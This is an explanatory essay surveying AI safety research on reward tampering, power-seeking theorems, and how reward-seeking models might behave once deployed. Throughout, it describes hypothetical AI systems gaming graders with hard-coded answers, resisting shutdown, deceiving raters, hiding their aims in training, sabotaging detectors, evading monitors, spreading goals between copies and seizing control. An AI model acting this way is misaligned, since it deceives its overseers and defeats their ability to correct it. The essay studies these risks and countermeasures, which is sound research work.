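Forged inputs need a different remedy. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a reply to Ring and Orseau, proposes defining the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its raw inputs. Such an agent wouldn't use the delusion box to fake the sight of a repaired library, because its model would still represent the library as damaged. The paper accepts that this works only if the model is accurate, but notes that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

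Everitt and colleagues show that design principles of this kind, used together, can remove both incentives, so capability alone does not make tampering inevitable. But the principles require designers to write down the rule by which their agent evaluates plans, and nobody writes that rule for a language model. The optimiser adjusts billions of weights, and any planning the model does emerges from that process. Of the proposals so far, Google DeepMind's MONA method comes closest to a version for language models, because it changes which consequences training reinforces without intervening directly in the model's reasoning.

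### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent that has to learn what earns reward would come to focus on the reward signal. They don't assume that the agent wants the signal from the start. Their article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, explains the argument for general readers.

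In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives the camera's reading as its reward. Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent can't tell from them which one determines its reward. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Its reward will then be 1 even if the box displays a lower number, which would show that the reward follows the camera. No observation could show otherwise, because the reward is defined as the camera's reading.

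Suppose, for illustration, that the agent expects a reward of 0.9 per step from the box, gives the camera explanation a 1% chance, and would lose a full step's reward of 1 by testing it. If the camera explanation is right, the agent gains 0.1 at every later step. With 10,000 steps left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10, ten times the reward lost by testing. With 100 steps left, the expected gain is 0.1, which is less than the loss. An agent with enough steps left should therefore test even an explanation it finds unlikely.

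The danger to people comes from what the agent does next. Cohen and colleagues expect it to keep raising the probability that the camera sees a 1 for ever. More energy can always reduce some remaining risk to the camera, whether from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, so the agent competes with humanity for all the energy there is. In plain words, the whole argument needs six assumptions:

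1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of a test.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera explanation.
4. The test puts little reward at risk.
5. It is possible for an agent to gain enough power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a direct contest.

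The first four assumptions lead to the conclusion that the agent interferes with its reward. Adding the last two leads to the conclusion that this interference is catastrophic. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* likewise makes the conclusion about energy depend on two assumptions.

Critics mostly object to what the first assumption must mean for the argument to work. A monk may realise that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because he doesn't want to become someone who pursues drugs. Similarly, a model could understand exactly where its reward comes from without wanting it. Alex Turner, who also led the best-known work on power-seeking theorems, argues that trained models do not generally aim at reward. Defenders of the argument reply that a model which revises its idea of success to fit the rewards it observes,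 and then pursues success, is in practice maximising reward. That is true of a model that keeps learning its goal from reward, but not of one that has a settled goal and uses reward only to learn how to reach it.

The third assumption is also doubtful for language models. Before any reinforcement learning, a model has been trained on a great deal of text about what software tests are for, so it may well start with a strong bias towards treating the goal as fixing the code. Most language models are also never shown their reward as a number, so they could not directly run the experiment with the paper. The argument also needs an agent that cares about its reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted agents, imitation of humans and aversion to risk as possible ways to avoid the problem, and raise concerns about each.

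### Counting the goals that favour staying on

The power-seeking theorems leave the agent's goal unspecified. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2021, studies agents in a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical model of an environment with a fixed list of states, in which the agent always knows its current state and each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. A reward function, which assigns a number to every state, represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

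A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent must end up in one of four states. It reaches one by shutting down, and the other three, A, B and C, by staying on. It then remains in that state forever, receives the state's reward at every step, and cares only about its long-run average reward. Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is optimal with probability 1/4 and staying on is optimal with probability 3/4.

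Turner and colleagues avoid the random draw by taking any reward function and counting its permutations, which are the ways to assign the same rewards to different states. The rewards 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in six of them, and in the other eighteen the agent should stay on. They prove that the same kind of majority exists whenever an environment has the right symmetries. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who has died is stuck on one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of different outcomes. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though very few of them resemble the actual score.

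They define the power of a state as the average, over many goals, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest discounted reward the agent can collect from state s under a given goal, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E takes the average over goals. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In the four-state case, shutting down has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. Staying on has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. (That this equals the probability of avoiding shutdown is a coincidence.)

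### What the count leaves out

The figure of 3/4 is an average over goals, but training uses one reward function. Suppose that the developers give a reward of 1 for shutting down once the work is finished and 0 for A, B and C. The optimal policy then shuts down every time. Three of the four permutations of these rewards put the 1 on A, B or C instead, but the developers didn't choose among them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but answer that it may still be hard to find one that avoids harmful incentives. That worry is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

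The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. If the agent can shut down in three distinguishable ways, each with its own random reward, there are six end states, and the probability of avoiding shutdown falls from 3/4 to 1/2 even though the agent has not changed.

The same arithmetic applies to every end state. If C is the state in which the agent controls the laboratory, the optimal policy also avoids C with probability 3/4. Deriving an incentive to take over the laboratory requires assuming that control opens up outcomes the agent could not otherwise reach. That may often be true, but it is a claim about the environment that needs defending case by case. Even then, the route to more power can be a detour. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which, with rewards drawn evenly at random, the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the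 time.

The theorems' conditions also limit what they prove. The shutdown result covers agents that maximise long-run average reward, although Turner and colleagues expect something similar for agents that discount the future only slightly. Irregular randomness in the environment can break the symmetry that the main theorem needs. Critics add that the results don't apply where the agent can reverse its action, since both choices then leave the same outcomes within reach. Turner and colleagues think that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. But they say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, and that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

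Counting across possible goals adds little for a true reward maximiser, because its goal is already known. Whether it works or seizes control depends on the odds and payoffs in the threshold calculation. The theorems are more useful for thinking about a model whose goal is unknown.

### Goals that fit the training record

Researchers tried to bring the result closer to trained systems in two later papers. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. They examine many ways of making decisions and find that power-seeking tendencies follow if the procedure is "retargetable". Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if, whenever it picks the option with fewer outcomes, moving the rewards around can make it switch to the option with more. Reinforcement learning plausibly fits, because developers can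 train the same network towards very different ends by changing the reward.

That still leaves the problem of counting goals nobody would train for. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only goals under which everything the agent does in training is optimal. In the coin game, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" qualify, because the coin was always at the end during training.

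The agent then enters a situation it never met in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. Training has placed no limit on how its learned goal values these new states, so one can rearrange their values and get another goal that fits the training record equally well. The proof uses this freedom. Take any goal under which shutdown is best, and swap the value of shutdown with that of a state to which the agent could keep returning. The high value now pays out again and again, and shutdown is no longer the best choice. If there are *n* such states, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* partners that favour staying on. The share of goals that avoid shutdown is therefore at least

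n / (n + 1)

With three such states it is again 3/4, and with 99 it is 99%.

This result depends heavily on how the model rewards shutdown, although it looks much stronger because it is about goals that training might actually produce. In the four-state case above, the agent collected the shutdown reward for ever. Krakovna and Kramar let it collect that reward only once, while it can keep collecting the rewards of other states. Suppose that A, B and C are each one step away and γ is 0.99. The total from staying in one of them is then a hundred times its reward, so the agent prefers shutdown only if the shutdown reward is more than a hundred times the best alternative. With evenly drawn rewards, that happens about once in four million draws. The general bound of 3/4 doesn't show how strongly counting the shutdown reward only once favours staying on.

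The sign of the rewards matters just as much. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, so continuing to run can never lower the agent's total reward. Designers sometimes give an agent a small penalty for each step to make it finish quickly. If its goal consisted only of such penalties, the agent would have an incentive to shut down, because that would end them.

They acknowledge these simplifications, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal, that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the agent cares a good deal about the future. Two of their other assumptions seem especially remote from language models. The first is that the new situation is so different that the agent cannot get back to any state it met in training. A coding agent that starts work at a new company still finds files, tests and a command line. The second is that the learned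 goal is drawn at random from all the goals that fit training. The coin game suggests otherwise, because the agent kept running right in levels where the coin was elsewhere and showed no sign of attaching arbitrary values to the new levels. If a language model has learned to stop when its work is done, it will probably value stopping in unfamiliar settings too. Goals that continue a pattern in this way may be far more common after training than their share of all the goals that fit would suggest.

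### How much power, and for which agents

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that such results can support the conclusions people want to draw from them. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) addresses the broader idea behind them, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means, such as power, are useful for so many ends that a wide range of agents will pursue them. Thorstad contends that the case for AI as an existential risk needs a strong version of this thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes a version that strong.

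The four-state example shows why the strength of the thesis matters. An agent that avoids shutdown for most goals has a use for *some* power. To conclude that it would disempower humanity, one must also show that it would want a very large amount of power, that it would still want it after weighing the drawbacks and risks of getting it, and that it could succeed. Counting permutations shows none of this. Thorstad's objection is compatible with some AI systems seeking power, and evidence about how those systems behave could still show that they do.

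*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the thesis more support. It formalises both power and instrumental convergence, and concludes that the idea has some truth but may not help predict much. In many situations, no option gives an agent more power than the others across most goals. For example, an agent might have to choose between more computing hardware and wider access to a company's files, and which is more useful depends on its goal. Knowing that power is generally useful doesn't let us predict the agent's choice in such cases.

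The predictions improve when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an option that lets it bring about almost any outcome is better than the alternatives for almost any goal. This fits Mallen's argument that a model should prefer force to trust once force is nearly certain to work.

### From an optimal policy to a learned one

The tampering results for optimal policies are hard to dispute within their assumptions. An agent that maximises the reward it observes, and can alter that reward without anyone noticing, will alter it once it is confident enough that the method works. If its reward then depends on its continued operation, it will also protect itself. The power-seeking theorems are weaker. They show that in suitably symmetrical environments, an optimal agent would avoid shutdown under most rearrangements of its goal. A capable agent could therefore have a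 reason to resist shutdown even if nobody had built in a human-like urge to survive.

A learned policy may differ from an optimal one in what it aims at, and whether training produces a model that aims at reward is something no theorem here settles. It may also differ in what it can find. An optimal policy is the best of all possible policies, including ones that no training run would ever reach. If an obscure command would overwrite the score at no risk, and would earn more than the real repair, the optimal policy uses it. But a coding agent's weights change only in response to things it has done, so training cannot reinforce a command the agent has never tried. (A model that understands its grader might still work out the command by itself.)

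In an appendix, Turner and colleagues discuss how such ignorance affects power. In their example, going left leads to a choice of two outcomes and going right to a choice of three, but two of the outcomes on the right each require one exact action out of 10^(10^10), a one followed by ten billion zeros. The agent formally has more power on the right, but it will almost certainly never find those two actions, so in practice it has more choice on the left.

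They suggest measuring power by the best policy the agent knows, instead of the best that exists. If rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random in this environment has a power of 0.5. One that can reach three of the five outcomes has 0.75, and one that can reach all five has about 0.83. Current coding agents know many ways to get a patch past a test suite and probably very few ways to take over a data centre, so the option of a takeover adds little to their power by this measure. As models become more capable, they will find more of the options that exist, and the theorems about optimal policies will describe them better if they have the kind of goals the theorems assume.

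## What a reward maximiser would do in deployment, where reward may be absent

The agents in these theorems receive reward for as long as they run. So does Alex, the model in the takeover story Cotra tells in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, although readers often assume Alex has finished training. In the story, deployment is when Alex starts to affect the outside world, and the company, Magma, keeps training it on that work. The training signals could include human ratings, the efficiency of the chips Alex designs and the money it makes for Magma each day, so Alex always has a current reward to pursue. A model whose weights no longer change may have no reward to pursue, and then it is unclear what maximising reward would involve.

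### One coding agent in three situations

Suppose a company deploys the coding agent from the date-library example, and a user asks it to make the same repair in a private project that has no tests.

The company may still be training the agent during deployment, with a grader scoring some sessions afterwards. The agent would then have the same reasons as before to do the repair or to fake it. The fakes would probably get harder to spot. Redwood Research expects training on real use to remove the misbehaviour that people notice without removing the motive behind it. Training against whatever a monitor flags would teach the agent to evade the monitor. A very capable agent might also maintain the training code, which would give it a chance to tamper with its own updates.

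If reward strictly means a number that a training process assigns, an agent can't earn any once training has stopped for good. If the agent knows this and is a pure reward maximiser, a careful repair and an empty file are worth the same to it, so knowing that it maximises reward no longer helps predict what it will do.

Often the agent will be unable to tell whether a session counts for training, since a company can train on some sessions and not others without telling the model which. Let *q* be the agent's estimate of the chance that this session counts, and let R(a) be the reward it expects for action *a* if the session counts. The expected reward is then *q*R(a). Multiplying every action's reward by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best, so a pure maximiser does the same thing at *q* = 0.001 as at *q* = 1. It stops acting as it did in training only when it is certain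 that the session doesn't count.

Real models presumably have other motives too. Let V(a) measure how strongly those motives favour action a. Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of model. Some "condition" on being in training, meaning they act as though they are in training whatever the evidence. Others pursue reward less as they become more confident that they are not in training. As an illustration, in notation that is not Redwood's, a model that conditions maximises R(a) + V(a), while the other kind maximises *q*R(a) + V(a).

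Suppose the agent imagines someone running a few predictable tests. It expects a reward of 0.95 for a table of stored answers and 0.70 for a real repair, and its other motives favour the real repair by 0.05. If it conditions on being in training, it writes the table in every session. If it doesn't, it writes the table only when 0.25*q* is greater than 0.05, where *q* is the probability it assigns to being in training, so it does the real repair whenever *q* is below 20%.

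### Four things that "reward" could mean

During training, the things one might call the reward normally agree, so a model could learn to aim at any of them and behave the same way. Cotra discusses the recorded number, the number a human enters and the human's belief, and Redwood Research adds the value used in the weight update. Neither works out what a model with each aim would do in an ordinary job after training has stopped, so the middle column below is an inference.

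| What the agent aims at | An ordinary repair after training has stopped | An opportunity to take control |
|---|---|---|
| The number recorded in a data centre | Do well on whatever the company still logs, and neglect the rest | Edit the record and stop anyone from changing it back |
| The number a human enters | Please the users who leave ratings | Force people to enter high ratings |
| The human belief that the work is going well | Deliver a convincing repair and hide any faults | Control everything that people can see of the work |
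| The value used in the weight update | No recommendation, since there is no update | Restart training and set the value high |

Cotra gives extreme examples for the right-hand column. An agent that wants humans to enter high numbers could take them hostage. One that wants them to think well of its work could fake the logs and bug reports they ask to see, or change their minds more directly with drugs or cult methods.

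When training stops, only the weight updates are certain to end. Users nearly always form some opinion of the work, so an agent that seeks a good opinion still has a goal, and it will do the job about as well as the user can check. In a footnote, Cotra accepts that "maximising reward" is less precise in deployment than in the lab, but answers that some reward signals will still reach Alex and that maximising them, on any plausible reading, would be bad for humans. That is a fair answer for Alex, which Magma keeps training, but it doesn't cover an AI that cares about weight updates and knows there will be no more of them.

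Redwood Research also mentions models that aim at the score a reward model *would* assign. That score has a definite value even if nobody runs the reward model, so the absence of reward might not affect an agent with this aim. It would keep writing patches to suit the old reward model, including that model's mistakes. But it would have little reason to seize the scoring system, because tampering with it now would not change the score the original reward model would have given.

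A reward maximiser's behaviour in deployment also depends on whose reward it pursues. Woodruff and Mallen, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, compare models that care only about reward in the current episode with models that care about the rewards of every copy sharing their weights. Models may tend towards the wider aim at first, because their training text refers to an AI by a single name and companies train all its copies to have one consistent character. A model with this aim could still pursue reward in a session that earned none, because its behaviour there might affect how developers train other copies.

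Woodruff and Mallen describe a model that researchers deliberately trained to hack rewards and then asked to write instructions for a reward-hacking detector. The model reasoned about how to weaken the detector subtly, although nobody would use the detector on the current episode. Woodruff and Mallen call this weak evidence because the researchers had trained the model to misbehave. They tentatively estimate a 55% chance that near-future reward-seekers will care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that they will care more widely and protect that aim by hiding it during training, and a 20% chance that they will care more widely without protecting that aim.

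### Carrying on as though training had not stopped

An agent that finds no reward might act as if it were still in training. It would imagine the most likely way the session could be a training task and try to satisfy that task's grader. The user would get roughly the quality of work that training produced, including its faults. If the agent's graders in training ran only a few predictable tests, it might write the table of dates even for a user who has no tests.

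Training puts some pressure on an agent to keep working even when it thinks it has left training, because it will sometimes be wrong and lose reward if it slackens. Redwood Research points out that this pressure may be weak. If no training task ever makes the agent more than 90% sure that it is in deployment, training has never penalised anything it would do only when it is 99.9% sure.

This agent would presumably also treat a real chance to seize control as a training exercise, and do whatever it expected the exercise to reward. If its graders had always punished attempts to seize control, it might not try. But if it thought tampering would raise its score in training too, believing it was in training wouldn't stop it from tampering.

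Acting as if in training also requires the agent to guess which grader to imagine. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a 2026 list of research questions from Apollo Research, suggests that a model might learn separate rules for separate kinds of task, each based on a different assumption about what the grader checks. Good conduct learned on one kind of task would then be unlikely to carry over to another. In a session unlike any of those tasks, the agent would have little basis for guessing what a grader would check.

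### Falling back on other drives

A model that pursues reward less outside training would act more on its other desires. If it wants to help to some degree, its work could improve when reward is absent. Redwood Research thinks that a slightly virtuous model like this might do better safety research, or monitor other AIs more faithfully, once it believes that nobody will modify it. In the date library example, it would do the real repair because it would no longer have a reason to prefer the table.

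Without reward, though, the model needs a decent motive to fall back on. Apollo's researchers worry that training in good behaviour could teach a model only that the grader wants good behaviour and that it wants to please the grader. Where there is no clear grader, such a model would have no particular reason to act one way or another. A small wish for long-term power would also have more influence on what the model does. Redwood Research thinks that even a slight wish of this kind could lead to substantial sabotage aimed at later deployments, whether or not the model believes it is in training, because it may lose very little reward by doing so.

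Developers can try to protect the better motives with inoculation prompting. They tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed, so that doing so doesn't teach it to disregard what people want. They leave this permission out in deployment. Redwood Research expects the method to be very useful even if it removes reward-seeking only partly. Apollo's researchers expect it to slow the growth of reward-seeking but not stop it, and think it could speed up that growth if the model hadn't noticed any conflict between the reward and the developers' wishes.

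### Reflecting and adopting a new aim

Redwood Research also considers an AI that has striking evidence that there is no reward, because its own work has transformed its surroundings and it knows that the developers don't train on deployment. Wanting a high reward made sense throughout training, but now there is no reward to want. The AI may also notice that much of what happens next depends on what it decides to want. It might then think through what to want, and Redwood Research considers the outcome very hard to predict.

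Mallen gives two reasons to doubt that the AI would settle on reward again. First, the concept fits few of the choices open to a very powerful system. It is unclear what "maximise reward" implies when the AI fully controls the reward process, let alone what it implies about how to use the stars. Second, an AI that wants reward now doesn't thereby want to keep wanting it, whereas a long-term aim gives an AI a reason to preserve that aim. Even a small long-term aim could therefore displace the desire for reward. Woodruff and Mallen also speculate that an AI might come to see the line between its own episode and others as arbitrary, and start to care about reward in all of them.

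The second of these reasons is weaker than it looks. Mallen acknowledges in a footnote that a firm rule against becoming disloyal to the developers would also lead an AI to resist such a change, and that some short-term aims could too.

An AI that had adopted a new aim might still do its job, either because the aim happened to require it or because stopping would reveal the change, but nobody could rely on this for long. The kind of reflection that leads to a new aim seems most likely in a very capable system that thinks at length without supervision. It seems unlikely in an agent repairing a date library, whose session looks much like thousands of training tasks. It is also less likely if training continues, since reward then has a clear meaning.

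### An ambition that starts in one copy

A model's motives might also change during deployment. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model a fairly harmless wish for reward, so that training can attach any cheating it reinforces to that wish. One requirement is that the model's motives stay the same throughout deployment unless the developers choose to change them. The essay warns that reflection, new information and deliberate attacks could each make a safe model unsafe.

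Mallen's main worry about this, in Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers, is that one copy of a model adopts an ambitious goal and passes it on. The goal could arise by chance, from an unusually ambitious task given to that copy, or from a cover-up that requires further cover-ups. The copy could then influence others through memory files, workplace chat, shared code or training updates. As a real but much less serious example of a trait spreading this way, Mallen cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X.

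Mallen considers this the most plausible way for AI systems inside a company to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though he considers all such ways implausible for now. Even a rare event could matter. For example, if one session in a million produced an ambitious goal, a company that ran a million sessions would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If each affected session passed the goal to 0.5 others on average, an outbreak would reach an average of only two sessions, including the original, but with an average above 1 it could keep growing.

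For a reward-seeker, the first step could be very small, from wanting reward for this episode to wanting it for all episodes. Woodruff and Mallen note that these aims are similar and usually lead to the same actions, so notes left by one copy might move another from the first aim to the second. Developers would probably have finished most of their evaluations by then. Continued training might reverse this change, because when episodes interact, a copy that helps another can lose reward. But an ambitious model could score well most of the time and save its subversion for rare opportunities.

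A reward-seeking agent that escapes supervision may not be able to rely on copies of itself. If it starts an unmonitored copy, that copy expects no training and so has no obvious reason to help. Mallen thinks the copy might help anyway, out of something like habit.

### Promises of reward from outsiders

Developers can satisfy many reward-seekers with few resources, and so can anyone else who can deliver the reward. Redwood Research describes an adversary, human or AI, who promises a model future reward if it helps against its developers. The promise would be believable if the adversary looked capable of taking over, since delivering the reward afterwards would take almost none of its resources.

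A model that finds no reward in deployment seems especially open to other sources of reward, because its developers offer it none. Redwood Research compares reward-seekers to hungry dogs, which work hard for a trainer who controls the food but are much less useful when the trainer can't see them or when they have found a spilled bag of food.

The kind of reward a model seeks affects who can bribe it. A thief who had copied the weights could run a real training update on them, which might satisfy a model that seeks such updates, but could offer nothing to a model that seeks good ratings from its own company's staff.

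An outsider might influence a model without contacting it. Whoever eventually holds power could reward past actions that helped them get it, and a model that expected this might start helping now. Redwood Research considers this plausible but quite uncertain. The incentive wouldn't affect a model that doesn't care what happens years later. For a model that does care, it would probably be strongest in high-stakes work such as monitoring other AIs, where many parties would want to influence the model's decision.

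### What developers could do about it

Continuing to train the model during deployment would give it a reward to pursue and make its motives less likely to drift, but would also make its misbehaviour harder to notice.

Developers could instead tell the model truthfully how they will judge its work. Redwood Research suggests reserving a trusted part of the prompt for this. For example, developers could write there that an expert will review and score a sample of this month's repairs. A reward-seeker that believed this could change its behaviour without further training, since it would only have to update its beliefs about what earns reward.

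The method depends on the company's record of honesty. A company might be tempted to lie once the weights are fixed, but Mallen expects future models to keep learning during deployment, if only through shared context, and so to discover the lie. Even an honest description directs the model only towards what someone can measure. Measuring results months later would capture more of what people want, but it could also teach the model to care about rewards far in the future, including those offered by outsiders.

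To stop an ambition from spreading, developers could restrict forms of memory that humans can't read and block unauthorised copies. They could also use monitors that keep no memory between sessions, and paraphrase what those monitors read so that hidden signals are less likely to survive. These measures lower one of the invented figures, the number of other sessions to which each affected session spreads the ambition. They can't reduce it to zero while agents share code and notes, which they need to do to work together.

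Audits throughout deployment could catch changes that an audit at the start would miss. Mallen criticises an early risk report by Anthropic for leaving out the spread of misalignment during deployment, and says a later one discusses it reasonably well. But if a single session out of a million has gone wrong, a random check of 1,000 sessions has only a 0.1% chance of including it. And if developers train away whatever the audits find, they favour models that the audits don't catch.

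Redwood Research also proposes a test of how easily a bad motive can spread. Researchers playing the attacker would control a small, perhaps random, share of a model's actions and have to cause a failure elsewhere. Ordinary control tests assume every copy is hostile, which is safer but provides little information about how motives spread.

The main proposal for countering promises from outsiders is satiation, which would leave a rival with little to offer. Another is to train several copies in situations that look identical but have reward functions designed by different people, and to deploy only the copy trained on the developers' rewards. The copies could not tell from the task whose rewards applied, so the hope is that they would learn to follow only the developers' incentives. Mallen also considers giving models false confidence that the developers will stay in control. He would do this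 mainly with monitors, because he expects undesirable side effects elsewhere.

### Why a good training record leaves the question open

Suppose an observer starts with Woodruff and Mallen's figures of 55% for a model that wants reward only on the current episode and 25% for one that wants it more widely but hides this. If both models would do each training task equally well, seeing ten thousand tasks done well leaves the odds at 55 to 25, because evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one of them.

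The reward can't separate such models either, because it depends only on visible behaviour, as Byrnes argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*.

Cotra applies the point to a model that really wants to help people but has learned to mislead its raters whenever that scores better. She argues that Magma would see exactly the same behaviour in the lab if the model had any of many other motives. That claim is too strong for real training, which never makes every model score perfectly, so a difference in motive may leave some trace, though developers have to know where to look for it.

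An appendix to Cotra's essay on Cold Takes suggests that Alex's behaviour during training may show what it cares about. Given a chance to tamper with its reward, Alex may take it if it cares about short-term reward and pass it up if it cares about something longer-term. Such chances may be rare, though, and ordinary ways of earning reward may be easier.

Woodruff and Mallen suggest another test. Some developers train a model to confess, in a separately scored episode, to any cheating it has just done. A model that cares about the rewards of all its copies might keep quiet so that developers don't close the loophole, even though it would lose reward on the confession. But a model that was careful to hide this wider aim would confess like any other, so the test would miss it.

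The Apollo researchers' measure of reward-seeking can't identify schemers either. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes changing what a model believes about the grader's power over its long-term goals. A model that pleases the grader only to protect those goals should then behave differently.

No test of this kind can safely include a real opportunity to take over, and a capable model might recognise a staged one. Cotra passes on an example from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in which a patient model could wait until someone factors an extremely large number. This would take too much computation for a training exercise but will probably happen eventually.

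## Whether training produces models that maximise reward

Cotra's takeover story and the tampering theorems both assume an agent that aims at reward, but reinforcement learning may never produce one. Cotra has estimated a roughly 50% chance that a capable model would care about some version of reward. Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, predicts that ordinary training alone will not turn a model into a reward maximiser. They disagree about whether, and how, a number in the training code could become a goal of the model.

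### Reward as a training signal

Turner made his case in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one. In the date-library example, such an agent would rather leave the bug in place and score 1 than fix it and score 0.

His main example of learning is someone going out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as the thought that the shop is nearby. It strengthens a thought about reward only if the person was having one. Similarly, a robot that earns reward for binning rubbish learns to notice rubbish and pick it up. It may later work out that its trainer's button causes the updates, but it has no reason to seize the button, because pressing it would only strengthen the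 habit of pressing it. A robot that cares about tidiness even has a reason to avoid the button, since it can foresee that pressing it would turn it into a robot that no longer tidies.

Turner also rejects two common arguments for expecting reward maximisers. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with the optimal policy, but they require conditions that no real agent meets, such as trying everything. If they applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world to take cocaine. (He accepts that AIXI, the ideal agent Ring and Orseau started from, would maximise reward, but knows of no real training method that leads towards it.)

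The other argument is that selecting models for high reward must produce models that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for genetic fitness, yet most people care about other things. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for seeking reward.

Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates part of this in simpler terms. People often compare reinforcement learning to giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. Ringer thinks it is more like asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. This produces a dog that sits on command without any dog ever getting a biscuit.

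Ringer still thinks deception is possible. If raters approve of misleading work, training strengthens whatever produced it. Training might also produce a model with an internal goal that closely tracks the ratings, and that model would have a reason to deceive. After rereading Cotra with this in mind, Ringer came to think that models could play the training game, but no longer that they certainly would.

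Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, doubts that a model would naturally want reward, because reward is abstract and a model doesn't observe it while acting. People find it much easier to care about their children than about their genes for much the same reason. Ngo also thinks the goal of getting reward would carry over awkwardly from training to deployment. A model that wanted reward above all would spend each deployment trying to persuade people to add the session to the training data, and people would notice.

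Ngo accepts that a model might come to want reward if training went on long enough. He suspects that by then AI would already have killed us or solved the alignment problem. He expects models to care about reward to some extent, but thinks more concrete goals would motivate any serious attempt to gain power.

### Models that already know about reward

Turner's argument relied in part on the assumption that an artificial agent would have other aims before it understood reward, just as people value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner withdraws this part of the argument in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022,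 partly because a model that regards itself as a clever AI may imitate the clever AIs in its training text.

Turner still predicts that reward maximisation won't arise spontaneously. He says a published result would prove him wrong if it showed a model choosing reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. The model would have to learn this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations, and try to influence the reward signal itself. Hard-coding the answers to tests wouldn't count. Turner calls that specification gaming, and says that almost everything people now call reward hacking is of this kind.

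Some cases are hard to classify. In the comments on Turner's later essay, one reader describes an AI that had to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer to return zero. Another reader replies that the timer is an input to the reward, like a camera, so the AI hadn't touched the reward itself.

A third commenter thinks that OpenAI's model o3 does want to "solve the task", in a sense closer to satisfying the grader than to doing what the user meant. It will tamper with tests, but it probably wouldn't short-circuit its own reward if it could. The commenter sees the evidence as counting against pure reward optimisers but for partial fitness-seekers, which seems fair. A user waiting for a working date library may see no difference between the two. Developers have more reason to care, because securing the reward process would be more urgent if a model aimed at the reward itself.

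Steven Byrnes has a different reason for thinking that language models don't maximise reward. He worries more about reinforcement learning than Turner does, because he expects an AI built mainly on reinforcement learning and planning to pursue its reward function ruthlessly. But he exempts language models because, he says, they still get most of their abilities from imitating text. One sympathetic reader adds that every advance since the first text predictors has made models more like the kind Byrnes fears. If that is right, his reason for the exemption gets weaker as developers do more reinforcement learning.

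### Predicting scores without knowing motives

Paul Christiano's reply to Ngo depends little on what goes on inside the model. He argues that developers select a policy because it finds creative ways to earn reward on a very wide range of tasks, so one of the safest predictions about it in a new situation is that "it will get a lot of reward". Cotra similarly thinks Alex would try hard to maximise reward in most cases, whether it valued reward for its own sake or sought it to protect another aim.

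Christiano also answers the red-object example, which assumes that redness and reward always coincide. In real training, the model does the task, a rater believes that it did the task, the rater enters a high reward, and the optimiser strengthens the behaviour. Because raters make mistakes, they will be happy with bad work in many cases. In those cases, a model that cares about the rater's opinion scores higher than one that cares only about the work.

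He also disagrees with Ngo about deployment. Suppose a model gives up some reward to get its session into the training data. If it succeeds, training on the low reward makes that sacrifice less likely. If it fails, the session produces no update. Training therefore favours a model that ignores its effect on whether the session is used for training and maximises reward on the assumption that it will be.

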